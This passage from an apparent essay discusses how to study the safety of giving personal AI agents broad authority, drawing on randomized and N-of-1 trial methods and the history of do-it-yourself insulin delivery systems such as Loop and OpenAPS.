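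Weighting also cannot represent people who are missing altogether. METR's second trial included no developers who refused to do any of their work without AI, so none of its participants' results could stand in for theirs.

### Paying people to comply

METR suggested running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, so that fewer people would refuse or withhold tasks. This could work for questions about speed, which a day's work can help answer, but it is less suited to safety because a forgotten permission may take months to cause trouble.

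Paying heavy users to give up their agents would also be expensive. If Ruth's agent saves her $40 worth of time a day, researchers would have to pay her at least $1,200 to go without it for a month, and more if she dislikes doing the paperwork herself. People who accept a fixed fee will tend to be those who would miss their agents least, so payment reduces the selection bias without removing it. The same problem limits trials in which each person alternates between periods with and without an agent, because participants still have to agree to the periods without one.

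Some people will also accept the money and use AI anyway. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. The experts suggested restricted laptops, monitoring, and a final amnesty that would let participants admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. In METR's first trial, screen recordings showed AI use in three of the 54 tasks where it was forbidden, apparently by accident in at least one case.

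Requiring people to use an agent creates a different problem, because it discourages them from giving up on a bad one. Giving up is one of the main ways people protect themselves, so the trial may find more harm than users would suffer if they were free to stop. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) asked 19 developers to try using AI for all their tasks, and acknowledged that developers would give up on the agent more readily in ordinary work.

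### Randomizing an invitation

Researchers can also let participants decide whether to use an agent and randomize only the encouragement. They might offer a random half of the participants a free subscription and help setting up an agent, then compare everyone who received the offer, including those who declined it, with everyone who didn't. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis. Because the offer was random, the two groups should be alike at the start.

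Suppose researchers make the offer to 10,000 people and not to another 10,000. In the group that gets the offer, 25% delegate heavily, compared with 5% in the other group, and 3% suffer serious losses, compared with 2%. The offer has produced 2,000 extra heavy delegators and 100 extra serious losses, so heavy delegation raised the risk of a serious loss by about 5 percentage points among the people the offer persuaded.

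The estimate is imprecise because most people behave the same way with or without the offer. Even with 20,000 participants, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 7 points. With 2,000, it would run from about −2 to 12, so the study couldn't show whether delegating was harmful. The median trial discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants.

Dividing by 2,000 also requires that the offer affect losses only by persuading people to delegate. If the free help included a lesson on spotting forged invoices, the lesson could protect even those who declined the agent, and the calculation would make delegating look safer than it is.

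*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment in which 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with access to a different kind of AI help in each game. In one game, players could let an agent make and carry out decisions for them, and 64.6% used it for at least one offer. Access to the agent raised a player's average gain by 0.028 on the study's scale. Dividing that by the share of players who used the agent gives a gain of 0.043 for those players, although neither figure was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

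The players without AI came from an earlier experiment, so access to AI was not randomly assigned. Access also seemed to affect people who weren't using the agent, since trades that players proposed by hand produced larger gains in games with AI access than in games without it. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the 0.043 as a combination of the effects of a player's own delegation and other players' delegation. Personal agents write to people who don't have one, so they could have similar effects on others.

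Only 19% of the players said they would choose the delegate again, compared with 44% for an advisor that left the decision to them. Another limit of using invitations is that the estimate may not apply to Ruth, who would delegate with or without one. The extra losses in the example come from people who delegate only when encouraged, so she adds nothing to the difference between the groups.

To study people like Ruth, researchers could randomly assign conditions they would accept. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody had to give up AI, so the most devoted users had less reason to stay away. A similar safety trial could require a randomly chosen group of heavy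 delegators to approve payments above $500. The trial would show whether this prevents losses, but not whether Ruth would be safer paying her own bills.

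## N-of-1 trials: experiments on one person

A group trial estimates an average effect, but Ruth wants to know how delegating affects her. If researchers found that giving agents broad authority adds an average of one hour of repairs a week, she might have no extra repairs or five extra hours of them. Doctors face the same problem when a drug helps most patients but not the one they are treating. One way to address this is an N-of-1 trial, a randomized experiment in which a single person alternates between two conditions over several periods.

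Doctors already try treatments on individual patients and watch what happens. In *Determining Optimal Therapy* (1986), Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues called this everyday practice highly susceptible to bias. But they noted that nobody had run large trials for many disorders, and that the results of existing trials could be hard to apply to an individual. Their article introduced the label "N of 1", according to the James Lind Library, which documents the history of medical trials.

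### How the method works

Suppose a patient wants to know whether a painkiller helps her knee. Before starting, she and her doctor choose one main outcome, such as a daily pain score, and decide how many periods to run. If they tracked twelve unrelated outcomes and picked the best one afterwards, a useless drug would have a 46% chance of passing the usual 5% test on at least one. *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015* (Shamseer, Sampson and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 100 trial reports in which 79% did not name a main outcome.

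CENT is the guideline for reporting N-of-1 trials. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* lists it as one of the field's two main guidelines, and the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, which updates the general rules for reporting trials, recommends continuing to use CENT for now.

The patient and her doctor next divide the trial into pairs of periods, one on the drug and one on a placebo, and toss a coin to decide which comes first in each pair. Since they compare neighboring weeks, a slow change such as the arrival of winter affects both about equally. The coin also prevents her from saving the drug for weeks when she already feels better. But in about 22% of trials with six pairs, the coin will put the same condition second at least five times, and if her knee is steadily healing, that condition will look better than it is. Where a trend is likely, Shamseer and colleagues describe alternating the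 order, with the drug first in one pair and second in the next.

Between periods there may be a washout, a gap that lets one treatment wear off before the next begins. The guideline quotes a trial of the painkiller tramadol that had three pairs of six-day periods, with two days off between periods. Without a washout, the drug might still be working during the placebo period. This carryover would make the difference between the drug and the placebo look too small.

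Blinding deals with expectations. A pharmacist prepares pills that look identical, so neither the patient nor the doctor knows which ones she is taking.

At the end of the trial, the experimenter subtracts one score from the other within each pair of periods and averages the differences. The standard error, which measures how far that average is likely to be off by chance, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Treating every day as a separate observation would exaggerate the precision, because one bad day often follows another.

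In a trial with few pairs, chance alone can produce a large difference. In another trial that the guideline quotes, a woman with migraine took feverfew, a herbal remedy, for two weeks and placebo for two weeks, then repeated both in reverse order. She averaged 1.5 attacks a week on feverfew and 3.0 on placebo, or about six attacks against twelve over four weeks of each. The investigators concluded that feverfew clearly worked for her. But if it did nothing and each attack were equally likely to fall in either condition, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 24% of the time.

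### When it works

*CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015 Statement* (Vohra, Shamseer and colleagues, 2015) describes the method as ideal for chronic, stable conditions and for treatments that start and stop working quickly. If the patient's knee heals halfway through, there is no pain left for the drug to relieve. A slow drug may not start working before its week ends, and a drug with lasting effects will distort the results of the following weeks.

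The outcome must also occur often. Someone with knee pain can record a pain score every day, but someone who has a seizure every two years would learn almost nothing from a twelve-week trial.

Heartburn meets all these conditions. In a trial of the drug cimetidine, each patient received six pairs of doses, with one real dose and one placebo in each pair. Patients took a dose when they needed relief and recorded the effect three to six hours later.

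### SAMSON

The trial most relevant to safety tested whether a treatment was causing harm. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes SAMSON, which enrolled 60 people who had stopped taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, because of intolerable side effects. Each person received 12 bottles, one for each month. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty, in random order. Participants scored their symptoms daily on a phone app, from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable), and 49 of them completed the year.

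| Months | Average symptom score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 12.1 to 18.7 |
| Statin | 16.3 | 13.0 to 19.6 |

Statins made these people feel worse, but placebo made them feel almost as bad. Dividing the increase in symptoms on placebo by the increase on statins gives a ratio of 0.90, so about 90% of the extra symptoms also appeared when the tablets contained no drug. Doctors call this a nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. The symptoms were still real. Participants stopped their tablets early in 22% of statin months and 17% of placebo months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Six months after the trial, half of the 60 participants were taking statins again.

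The researchers needed the months without tablets, as well as those on statins and placebo, to distinguish the nocebo effect from aches that the participants would have had anyway.

SAMSON also shows why informal tests mislead people. Someone who stops a drug when they feel worst will probably improve whatever they do, and someone who restarts it when they feel well will probably get worse. Both changes make the drug seem to blame. In the trial, even rapid relief after stopping statins didn't show that they had caused the symptoms, because symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped statins and on 60% of those when they stopped placebo. Ruth's test would mislead her in the same way if she withdrew her agent's authority after a terrible week and restored it after a quiet one.

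The trial was less successful at its original aim of calculating a ratio for each person. Some participants had about the same symptoms on statins as without tablets, or fewer, so calculating their ratios meant dividing by numbers close to zero. The individual ratios gave a result of 2.2, with an interval from −62.3 to 66.7, which is too wide to be useful. The figure of 0.90 comes from pooling everyone, so SAMSON is good evidence about the group but much weaker evidence about most of its members. It also tested only one dose of one statin, on people whose symptoms had begun within two weeks, and could have missed side effects that build up slowly.

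A similar trial, StatinWISE, also found little difference between statins and placebo, with average scores of 1.68 and 1.85 on a ten-point scale. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) concludes that the two trials together support a significant nocebo effect.

### PREEMPT

A reliable answer doesn't necessarily make anyone better off. *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials* (2018) reports the PREEMPT trial, which tested whether running an N-of-1 trial helps the patient who runs it. Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues randomly assigned 108 people with chronic muscle, bone or joint pain to run one and 107 to usual care. With a clinician's help, each person in the N-of-1 group chose two pain treatments to compare. An app then reminded them which treatment to take each day and asked about their pain.

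After six months, pain interfered less with daily life in both groups. The N-of-1 group improved by 1.36 points more than the usual-care group on a scale from 41 to 78, but the 95% interval ran from 2.91 points better to 0.19 points worse, so the trial did not establish a benefit over usual care. Participants in the N-of-1 group reported sharing more in decisions about their medication, by 11.9 points (interval 2.6 to 21.2), and 88% of them said the app could help people like them.

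The gain may be small because the two treatments worked about equally well for many patients, so that choosing the better one hardly mattered. Patients also may not act on their results. *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials*, an analysis of 87 participants who finished their trials and received their results, reports that preferences changed, though not always in the expected direction. Ruth might likewise learn that broad authority takes more of her time but keep it because she enjoys not thinking about her bills.

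### The nearest thing to a trial of an AI assistant

No published N-of-1 trial in the medical sense appears to have tested an AI assistant. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) instead proposes using an AI model to suggest a treatment for a patient and an N-of-1 trial to check whether it works for them.

Research on AI coding tools often compares people with themselves. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of productivity, six of which made this comparison. They measured output or speed, using task times, commits (saved code changes) or lines of code, so they provide little evidence about harm. The trials by Becker and colleagues at METR also randomized each developer's tasks, but were designed to estimate an average across developers.

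The closest thing to an N-of-1 trial is an experiment that Mike Judge, a programmer, ran on himself. He had thought AI was making him about 25% faster until he read that the developers in METR's study had been wrong about their own speed. For each task, he estimated how long it would take by hand, tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recorded how long he took (Judge, 2025, *Where's the Shovelware?*).

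*Where's the Shovelware?* reports one man's trial of AI on his own work. His median result was 21% slower with AI, but after six weeks he could not tell from the data whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down, and he calculated that finding out would take another four months. He was confident that AI wasn't making him twice as fast, which is useful to know because many people were claiming gains that large. However, he knew which tasks used AI and that METR had found a similar slowdown, so his expectations may have influenced how he worked.

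Tossing a coin for each task suits a programmer who chooses a tool each time, but not a user who has given an agent standing authority to act while they do something else. Ruth gave her agent a payment card so that she wouldn't have to look at every bill, and tossing a coin for each one would make her do that. So her trial needs to randomize whole weeks.

### A trial for Ruth

*Evaluation of easy-to-implement anti-stress interventions in a series of N-of-1 trials*, a protocol for a study of physicians, provides a model. Over four weeks, each physician alternates weeks with and without an anti-stress exercise, and the researchers randomize which comes first.

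Ruth's trial could last twelve weeks, split into six pairs. In one week of each pair, the agent has broad authority and sends messages and pays bills as it does now. In the other week, it has narrow authority. It can still read her email, draft replies and prepare payments, but it needs her approval before sending or paying anything. She tosses a coin at the start of each pair to decide which kind of week comes first.

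Her outcome is the hours she spends repairing the agent's errors, for example by apologizing to clients or recovering a payment. She counts those hours toward the week in which the agent made the mistake, even if she discovers it later. She should wait perhaps a month after the last week before adding them up, or undiscovered errors will make the final pairs look too good. Here is one possible set of results, with invented numbers.

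| Pair | Broad authority (hours) | Narrow authority (hours) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The average difference is 1.5 hours, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2 ÷ √6, or about 0.82. With only six differences, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the average, instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from about −0.6 to 3.6 hours. Broad authority probably increases Ruth's repair time, but the data are also compatible with it saving her half an hour a week.

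This result is typical for a trial of this size. If the true difference were 1.5 hours and the weeks varied this much, six pairs would produce an interval that excludes zero only about a third of the time. She would need about 16 pairs, or 32 weeks, to raise that to 80%.

Ruth should record approval time as well as repair time, and decide beforehand to treat it as a separate outcome. Her agent does about 210 tasks a week. Approving all of them in narrow weeks, at one minute each, would take 3.5 hours, more than the 1.5 hours she would save on repairs. For comparison, Slashdot reports on a workplace survey in which most employees said they spend more than six hours a week managing their chatbots, though that includes gathering files as well as correcting mistakes.

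### Pooling many trials

Ruth's estimate would be more precise if other people ran the same trial. Researchers could combine the results in a hierarchical model, which has two levels. At the lower level, each person's weekly differences vary around that person's own true effect. At the upper level, the true effects vary around a group average. The model estimates both kinds of variation and moves each person's result toward the group average:

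personal estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × group average

Here w is the variance of true effects between people, divided by the sum of that variance and the person's squared standard error. The noisier a person's own data, the more the estimate for them depends on everyone else's.

Suppose 50 heavy delegators complete six pairs each, the group average is 0.5 hours, and true effects have a standard deviation of 1 hour. If the others' weeks vary as much as Ruth's, her w is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.67), or 0.6, and her estimate falls from 1.5 hours to 1.1. If the standard deviation were only 0.3 hours, her estimate would fall to about 0.6, because most of the 1.0 hour separating her from the group average would probably be luck. With the 1-hour standard deviation, the 95% interval for the group average runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 hours. The 50 trials together can show that people lose time on average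 when they give agents broad authority, even though few of the trials would show it alone.

SAMSON's main analysis used a hierarchical model, in which the effect of tablets could differ from person to person. Shamseer and colleagues write that researchers have not yet agreed on one way to pool N-of-1 trials. A hierarchical model also can't correct an error that all the trials share. If all 50 people overlook leaked documents, the group average will leave out those leaks too.

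### Ruth knows which week it is

Ruth's experiment can't be blinded the way a drug trial can, because she knows whether she is approving payments. It still qualifies as an N-of-1 trial because *Individual-centric N-of-1 trials*, a case study of giving up alcohol, uses a definition that doesn't require blinding. Her results are still biased by her knowing which condition she is in.

A payment to the wrong account is a more objective outcome than an ache, so a nocebo effect as large as SAMSON's seems unlikely. Ruth's expectations could still affect how hard she looks for errors. If she is nervous about broad weeks, she may search her sent mail more carefully then and find mistakes she would have missed in a narrow week. If she trusts the agent, she may search less carefully and miss more. Someone else could check a random sample of messages and payments from all twelve weeks without knowing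 which weeks they came from. This would help catch errors visible in the messages, but the checker might not recognize a promise that Ruth had never agreed to make.

Some other comparisons can be blinded. A company could switch between two models, or turn a background safety check on and off, without changing anything the user sees. Ruth could learn from such trials which version of the agent makes fewer errors, but not how much authority to give it.

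### The agent changes during the trial

Companies update agents constantly, so a trial of an agent can't assume, as a drug trial does, that the treatment in month eleven is the same as in month one. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down on average. Ten of them returned for a second trial, which began six months after the first one started, and they appeared to be faster with AI, although the range of uncertainty included no effect. The way a person uses familiar software can also change. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant's account, describes discovering that the coding tool Cursor can ring a bell when it has finished. The participant expected this feature to recover much of the time lost waiting.

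Pairing gives some protection against model updates. If an update arrives between the third and fourth pairs, both weeks of each later pair use the new model, so every comparison is still fair. But the average then combines results from two agents and might hide that one was much worse. An update in the middle of a pair is more damaging because the two weeks then differ in both model and authority. Ruth could keep the same model version for twelve weeks if her provider allows it, or repeat any pair that an update interrupts. Neither works well for 32 weeks, and by then the result may apply to a product that is no longer sold.

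### What carries over

Many agents store information about their users. Cursor, according to the same participant, tries to learn rules about what the user prefers and reuse them. Ruth might correct ten drafts during a narrow week, and the agent could use those corrections in the broad week that follows. Broad authority would then look safer than it would be if she used it all the time, because her supervision in the narrow weeks would be preventing some of the agent's errors in the broad ones. Carryover can also run from a broad week to a narrow one, if an instruction the agent scheduled in the broad week is still running.

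In this respect an agent can be easier to study than a drug. If the software allows it, Ruth could achieve a complete washout in a few minutes every Monday by restoring the agent's memory to the same saved copy and canceling anything it had scheduled. But she would then be testing an agent that forgets everything each week, and the one she normally uses may be better because it has had a year to learn her habits.

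No one can restore Ruth's own memory between weeks. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of 59 computer science students, found that those who used a coding agent were productive but understood their code poorly, which made it harder to extend in a later task. Scientific American similarly reports a concern that junior developers who rely too much on AI may find it harder to write code alone. If a broad week leaves Ruth less familiar with her clients' contracts, she may repair errors more slowly in the next narrow week. That would make the narrow week look worse than it should and shrink the difference between broad and narrow weeks.

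Slow loss of skill is even harder to detect. Suppose that after several months Ruth needs an extra hour a week to repair errors, whether the agent has broad or narrow authority. Subtracting one week's result from the other's in each pair removes that hour, just as it would remove the effect of winter on a painful knee. The trial could correctly show that broad and narrow weeks are equally good even as she got steadily worse at her job.

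### Actions that can't be undone

A washout also depends on the effects of a treatment wearing off. If the agent insults a client in week three and the client leaves, he is still gone in week four. Ruth then has fewer messages to answer and fewer chances for error in the remaining weeks, so losing the client could make the rest of the trial look safer.

She could hold every outgoing message and payment for an hour and give a trusted colleague a way to cancel them. This would make the trial safer, but it would test a milder form of delegation than the one she uses. Vohra and colleagues note that N-of-1 trials can help establish whether a treatment is causing adverse effects. That use makes most sense when the effects are temporary. It would be reckless to repeat an experiment six times if it could leak a contract.

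Ruth should also decide in advance when she will cut a week short. In an N-of-1 trial, a patient who can't tolerate one period can stop it and go on to the next. But if Ruth stops a broad week on Wednesday and counts only the hours so far, she gives the agent credit for four days on which it could not make a mistake. SAMSON had a similar problem with people who stopped their tablets early. Its researchers estimated the symptoms those people would have had if they had continued, instead of using their lower scores after stopping. Ruth probably has too little data for that, so she could restart the week, or at least report how many broad weeks she ended early.

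### Rare errors

Even a perfectly run trial would provide almost no evidence about the worst harms. Suppose broad authority leads to a serious error once in 200 weeks on average, and narrow authority prevents such errors entirely. In six weeks of broad authority, the expected number of serious errors is 6 ÷ 200, or 0.03. About 97 of every 100 such trials would include no serious error, and their results would look the same as if the danger did not exist.

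If the error did happen, the trial could become less conclusive. Suppose it adds 40 hours of repairs to Ruth's broad week in the second pair. The average difference rises from 1.5 hours to about 8.2, but the standard deviation rises from 2 to nearly 18, and the 95% interval runs from about −10 to 27 hours. Despite the 40 hours of repairs, she still could not conclude by the usual test that she loses time by granting broad authority.

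Pooling results from many people helps only slowly. About 33 people would have to complete the same trial before one serious error would be expected in total during their weeks of broad authority, and one error would be far too few to estimate how much narrow authority reduces the risk.

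## The quantified-self movement and home-built insulin systems

People ran looser versions of Ruth's experiment on themselves long before they had AI agents. In 2007 Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly, editors at Wired magazine, started a blog for anyone who wanted "self-knowledge through numbers". It grew into a movement called Quantified Self, whose members track things like their sleep, weight or mood and describe the results at meetings. By January 2014 they were meeting in 106 cities, according to *Understanding Quantified-Selfers' Practices in Collecting and Exploring Personal Data* (Choe, Lee and colleagues, 2014).

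Most quantified-self projects matter mainly to the person who ran them. But people with type 1 diabetes took a similar approach to a much riskier problem when they wrote software to set their own insulin doses. Within about eight years, US regulators had cleared a version of it. Their experience is the best precedent for learning about safety from people who hand over risky decisions to software before anyone has shown it is safe.

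### What self-trackers learn

Choe and colleagues analyzed videos of 52 talks from quantified-self meetings. Eighteen of the speakers were programmers or software engineers, and 18 had a health condition. Three mistakes came up repeatedly.

Beginners tracked too much. A personal trainer recorded 11 things for two years, couldn't work out what the data meant, and cut the list to two. Others recorded symptoms but not their possible causes. One woman measured her body for months before realizing that her health habits, and even her tracking habits, depended on her emotional state, which she hadn't tracked.

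The other common mistake was weak experimental design. One man suspected that beer was causing his allergy, so he drank a lot of it one night, felt terrible for days and concluded that it was the trigger. He had nothing to compare the result with, and heavy drinking can make people feel terrible even if they have no allergy.

A doctor with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, did much better. He compared what he had done just before each episode with his usual routine, and identified caffeine, the stress of flying, more than one glass of wine and public speaking as risk factors. Ruth could study her agent's mistakes in the same way without giving it up for a week. She might learn what tends to precede a mistake, but not whether she would make fewer mistakes if she did the work herself.

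The speakers still learned useful things. One tracked his bus trips for a month, found that they cost more and took longer than he had thought, and bought a bike. Another linked his panic attacks to driving and coffee, gave up coffee, and had fewer and milder attacks. He stopped tracking when he thought he had the disorder under control, and the attacks came back. These are probably some of the better results, since people who learned nothing useful from tracking have less reason to give a talk.

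In *A Conceptual Framework for Personal Science*, Wolf and De Groot (2020) define personal science as using empirical methods to explore personal questions, and divide it into questioning, designing, observing, reasoning and discovering. It is distinctive because the person with the question also chooses the method and interprets the result. They defend it roughly on the grounds that weak evidence is good enough for a decision that can be reversed, such as buying a bike when the buyer can go back to the bus. Lindsey Meyer, who suddenly lost the hearing in one ear, plotted its partial return during treatment. She could tell before her doctor did that the benefit was leveling off, and she didn't need to know whether the treatment works for other people.

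Wolf helped found the movement, so this is an insider's account, but it fairly describes what most members want. It also explains why a thousand such talks produce little general knowledge. Each person asks a different question and measures something different, whereas people with type 1 diabetes were all trying to control the same number, their blood glucose.

### Software that sets insulin

In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so patients have to take it. If they take too little, their blood sugar rises, which damages organs over the years and can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Taking too much causes hypoglycemia, or low blood sugar, and in severe cases the patient becomes confused, has a seizure or loses consciousness.

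Many patients wear an insulin pump and a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that takes a reading every few minutes. For years the two devices weren't connected, so patients had to read the monitor and adjust the pump themselves, even in the middle of the night. *From digital health to learning health systems* describes how Dana Lewis, who has diabetes and "no medical or technology background whatsoever", improved her own setup through a series of small self-experiments. According to The Hospitalist, a medical publication, she and her partner developed an algorithm that linked the two devices, and in 2015 they published the code for anyone to use. Their system is called OpenAPS, short for Open Artificial Pancreas System.

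Loop, an iPhone app that other volunteers developed the same year, works similarly. It predicts the user's blood sugar from recent readings, the insulin already delivered and the carbohydrates the user has entered. It then raises or lowers the pump's background flow of insulin to bring blood sugar toward a target the user set.

These users delegate heavily in most respects. The software has standing permission to adjust their insulin without approval for each change, and they can't take insulin back out of the body, although eating sugar can counteract it. But the software's authority is extremely narrow, because it can only change the flow of one drug.

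Loop originally worked only with certain Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured remote commands, so a security weakness made the project possible. *Evidence on User-Led Innovation in Diabetes Technology (The OPEN Project)* explains that users also had to build their own systems and run them at their own risk. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against unauthorized diabetes devices after a patient suffered an accidental insulin overdose, according to *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine*. That one case was evidence that such overdoses can happen, but it could not be used to estimate how often.

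### From satisfied users to the Loop study

The earliest evidence was much like today's evidence about AI agents. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, an interview study of women using open-source systems, every participant was highly satisfied. One called it "the easiest and safest my care has ever been". Another remembered the date in June 2018 when she first slept through the night, and said she was no longer afraid because her app would take care of things. Surveys collected self-reported results from more people. They include *Real-World Use of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems in Children and Adolescents* (Braune, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2019) and the multinational *Why #WeAreNotWaiting* (Braune, Gajewska and colleagues, 2021), both co-authored by Lewis.

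Users also pooled their device data and published analyses in journals, but the research was limited. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* cites a systematic review that found six observational studies, two case reports and one anecdotal study. All were small and relied on self-reports, and none was randomized.

Small clinical studies added data that doctors had collected. The usual measure is time in range, the share of the day a person's blood sugar is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* describes a Polish study in which 12 people raised their time in range from 68% to 79% in 12 weeks. It also describes a British comparison in which 30 users of home-built systems averaged 78.5%, while 38 users of a commercial system averaged 68.2%. The Polish study, *Safety and glycemic outcomes of do-it-yourself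 AndroidAPS hybrid closed-loop system in adults*, admitted only people who had used a pump for over a year and already knew how to use glucose monitors.

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) was much larger and followed people from the time they started using Loop. The researchers recruited them in 2019, partly by advertising to people ordering a radio part that Loop needs, and gave them no instructions on how to use the app. The 558 participants they analyzed were aged 1 to 71. For six months, participants' devices sent in data continuously, and the researchers asked them every week about serious problems.

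| | Before Loop | Six months on Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range, average | 67% | 73% |
| Time in range at night, average | 66% | 76% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL, median | 0.40% | 0.36% |
| Severe hypoglycemia per 100 person-years | 181 | 18.7 |

Time in range rose by 6.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 7.4), or about 1.6 hours a day. Participants had no confirmed cases of ketoacidosis and 51 confirmed episodes of severe hypoglycemia, five of which involved a seizure or loss of consciousness.

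The tenfold fall in severe hypoglycemia is the most striking result in the table and the least reliable. The earlier figure relies on participants' unchecked memories of the previous three months. During the study, the researchers counted an episode only if the description showed that the person had been too impaired to treat it without help. Some people may also have turned to Loop after an unusually bad few months and would probably have improved anyway. Lum and colleagues warn about the change in method and acknowledge that they had no control group.

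They attributed only one of the 51 episodes to Loop, but the cause of an episode is hard to judge from a description. An episode that looks like an ordinary result of diabetes might not have happened with a different dose, and Loop may have prevented others that nobody could count.

The researchers also excluded 241 of the 799 people who signed up, nearly all because they had supplied too little data. Someone who had a frightening low in the first week and went back to their old routine could easily be among them. Of the remaining 558, 77 later stopped sending Loop data. Fifteen of those had quit Loop, and nobody knows whether the other 62 had, so between 3% and 14% of the 558 quit.

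The fall in the rate of episodes is ambiguous for the same reason. The rate was 27.3 per 100 person-years in the first three months, so it must have been about 10 in the next three. Users may have learned to adjust their settings, or those having trouble may have stopped answering.

Despite these gaps, the study had both a count of confirmed severe events and a denominator, about 270 person-years. Accounts of AI agents almost never include both.

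### The CREATE trial and US clearance

The CREATE trial supplied the missing control group. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports that 44 people were randomly assigned to an open-source system built on the OpenAPS algorithm and 53 to a pump and a glucose monitor that did not communicate with each other. About half of the participants were children. The outcome, fixed in advance, was time in the target glucose range during the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

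The share of time that participants' glucose was in the target range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% without it. After adjustment, the difference in favor of the open-source system was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis.

This is strong evidence that the software controls blood sugar better than the alternative, but weaker evidence about the worst harms. The 44 people using it contributed only about 20 person-years of follow-up. If seizures and loss of consciousness occurred at the Loop study's rate of 1.8 per 100 person-years, there would be about a 69% chance of seeing none in a group that size during the trial.

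Most of the trouble came from the equipment, so a test of the algorithm alone would have missed it. About three months in, the batteries in the trial's pumps began draining within hours or days. The investigators had to delay recruitment while the pumps were refurbished, according to the trial's registry entry, ANZCTR's *Assessing efficacy and safety of Automated Insulin Delivery utilizing open source technology*. Two people withdrew from the open-source group, both because of connection problems, which were also the most common complaint in the Loop study.

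In 2023 the FDA, which had warned against home-built systems four years earlier, cleared Tidepool Loop, the organization Tidepool's version of the home-built system Loop. Lum and colleagues, who included Tidepool staff, had written that the application would rely on their study's data. The clearance covers Tidepool's version, and people who build their own copy still do so at their own risk.

Later research points the same way. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, report that a second randomized trial, which tested a similar system on 20 people for four weeks, raised no safety concerns. De Bock helped run CREATE, so his assessment is not independent. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, found that young Canadians did about as well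 on open-source systems as on a commercial one. The study included only people who had used their system for at least six months, so it left out anyone who gave up sooner.

### Were these users too unusual?

One objection is that people who build their own medical devices would do well with almost any treatment. The Loop study's participants fit that description. Most had good control of their blood sugar before they started, and 70% of those who reported their income lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year. McDermid (2022), in *OpenAPS closed-loop algorithm improves glucose control in formal trial*, notes that earlier studies mostly involved people who were comfortable with the technology and highly engaged with their own care.

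The CREATE trial answers much of this objection. Only 6% of the children and 18% of the adults had ever used an automated system. All the participants were willing to join, and the software was randomly assigned, so motivation can't explain the difference between those with and without it. Lewis said that the people who started with the lowest time in range gained the most, according to Drug Topics' *automated insulin delivery systems safe for type 1 diabetics*. If the software helped only experts, one would expect the opposite. The investigators had worried that the technical burden would make people drop out, but few did.

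However, the participants didn't build anything. They received a phone with the app already installed, along with training, clinic visits and an online group where they could ask each other questions. All had used a pump for at least six months, and the trial excluded people whose blood sugar was very poorly controlled. The app was locked down, and the investigators set the blood sugar targets. Diana Isaacs, a pharmacist not involved in the trial, told The Hospitalist that she wouldn't call it "a true mirror of the real world", because home users can choose their own settings. Some want lower targets than commercial systems allow, which leaves less room for error.

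CREATE shows that ordinary pump users can safely benefit from a system that experts set up for them, at least as far as a trial of this size can show safety. It doesn't show that they could assemble and adjust one alone. A similar trial of AI agents could take a setup that an experienced delegator has used for a year, lock its permissions, and give it to a random half of a group of newcomers. The trial would test the setup without requiring any heavy delegator to give up an agent.

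### Why the insulin evidence was so good

Researchers could combine hundreds of people's results because everyone measured time in range, and 73% means the same for a child in Ohio as for a retired engineer. But no single number covers both how tactfully Ruth's agent replies to a message and whether it pays a bill correctly.

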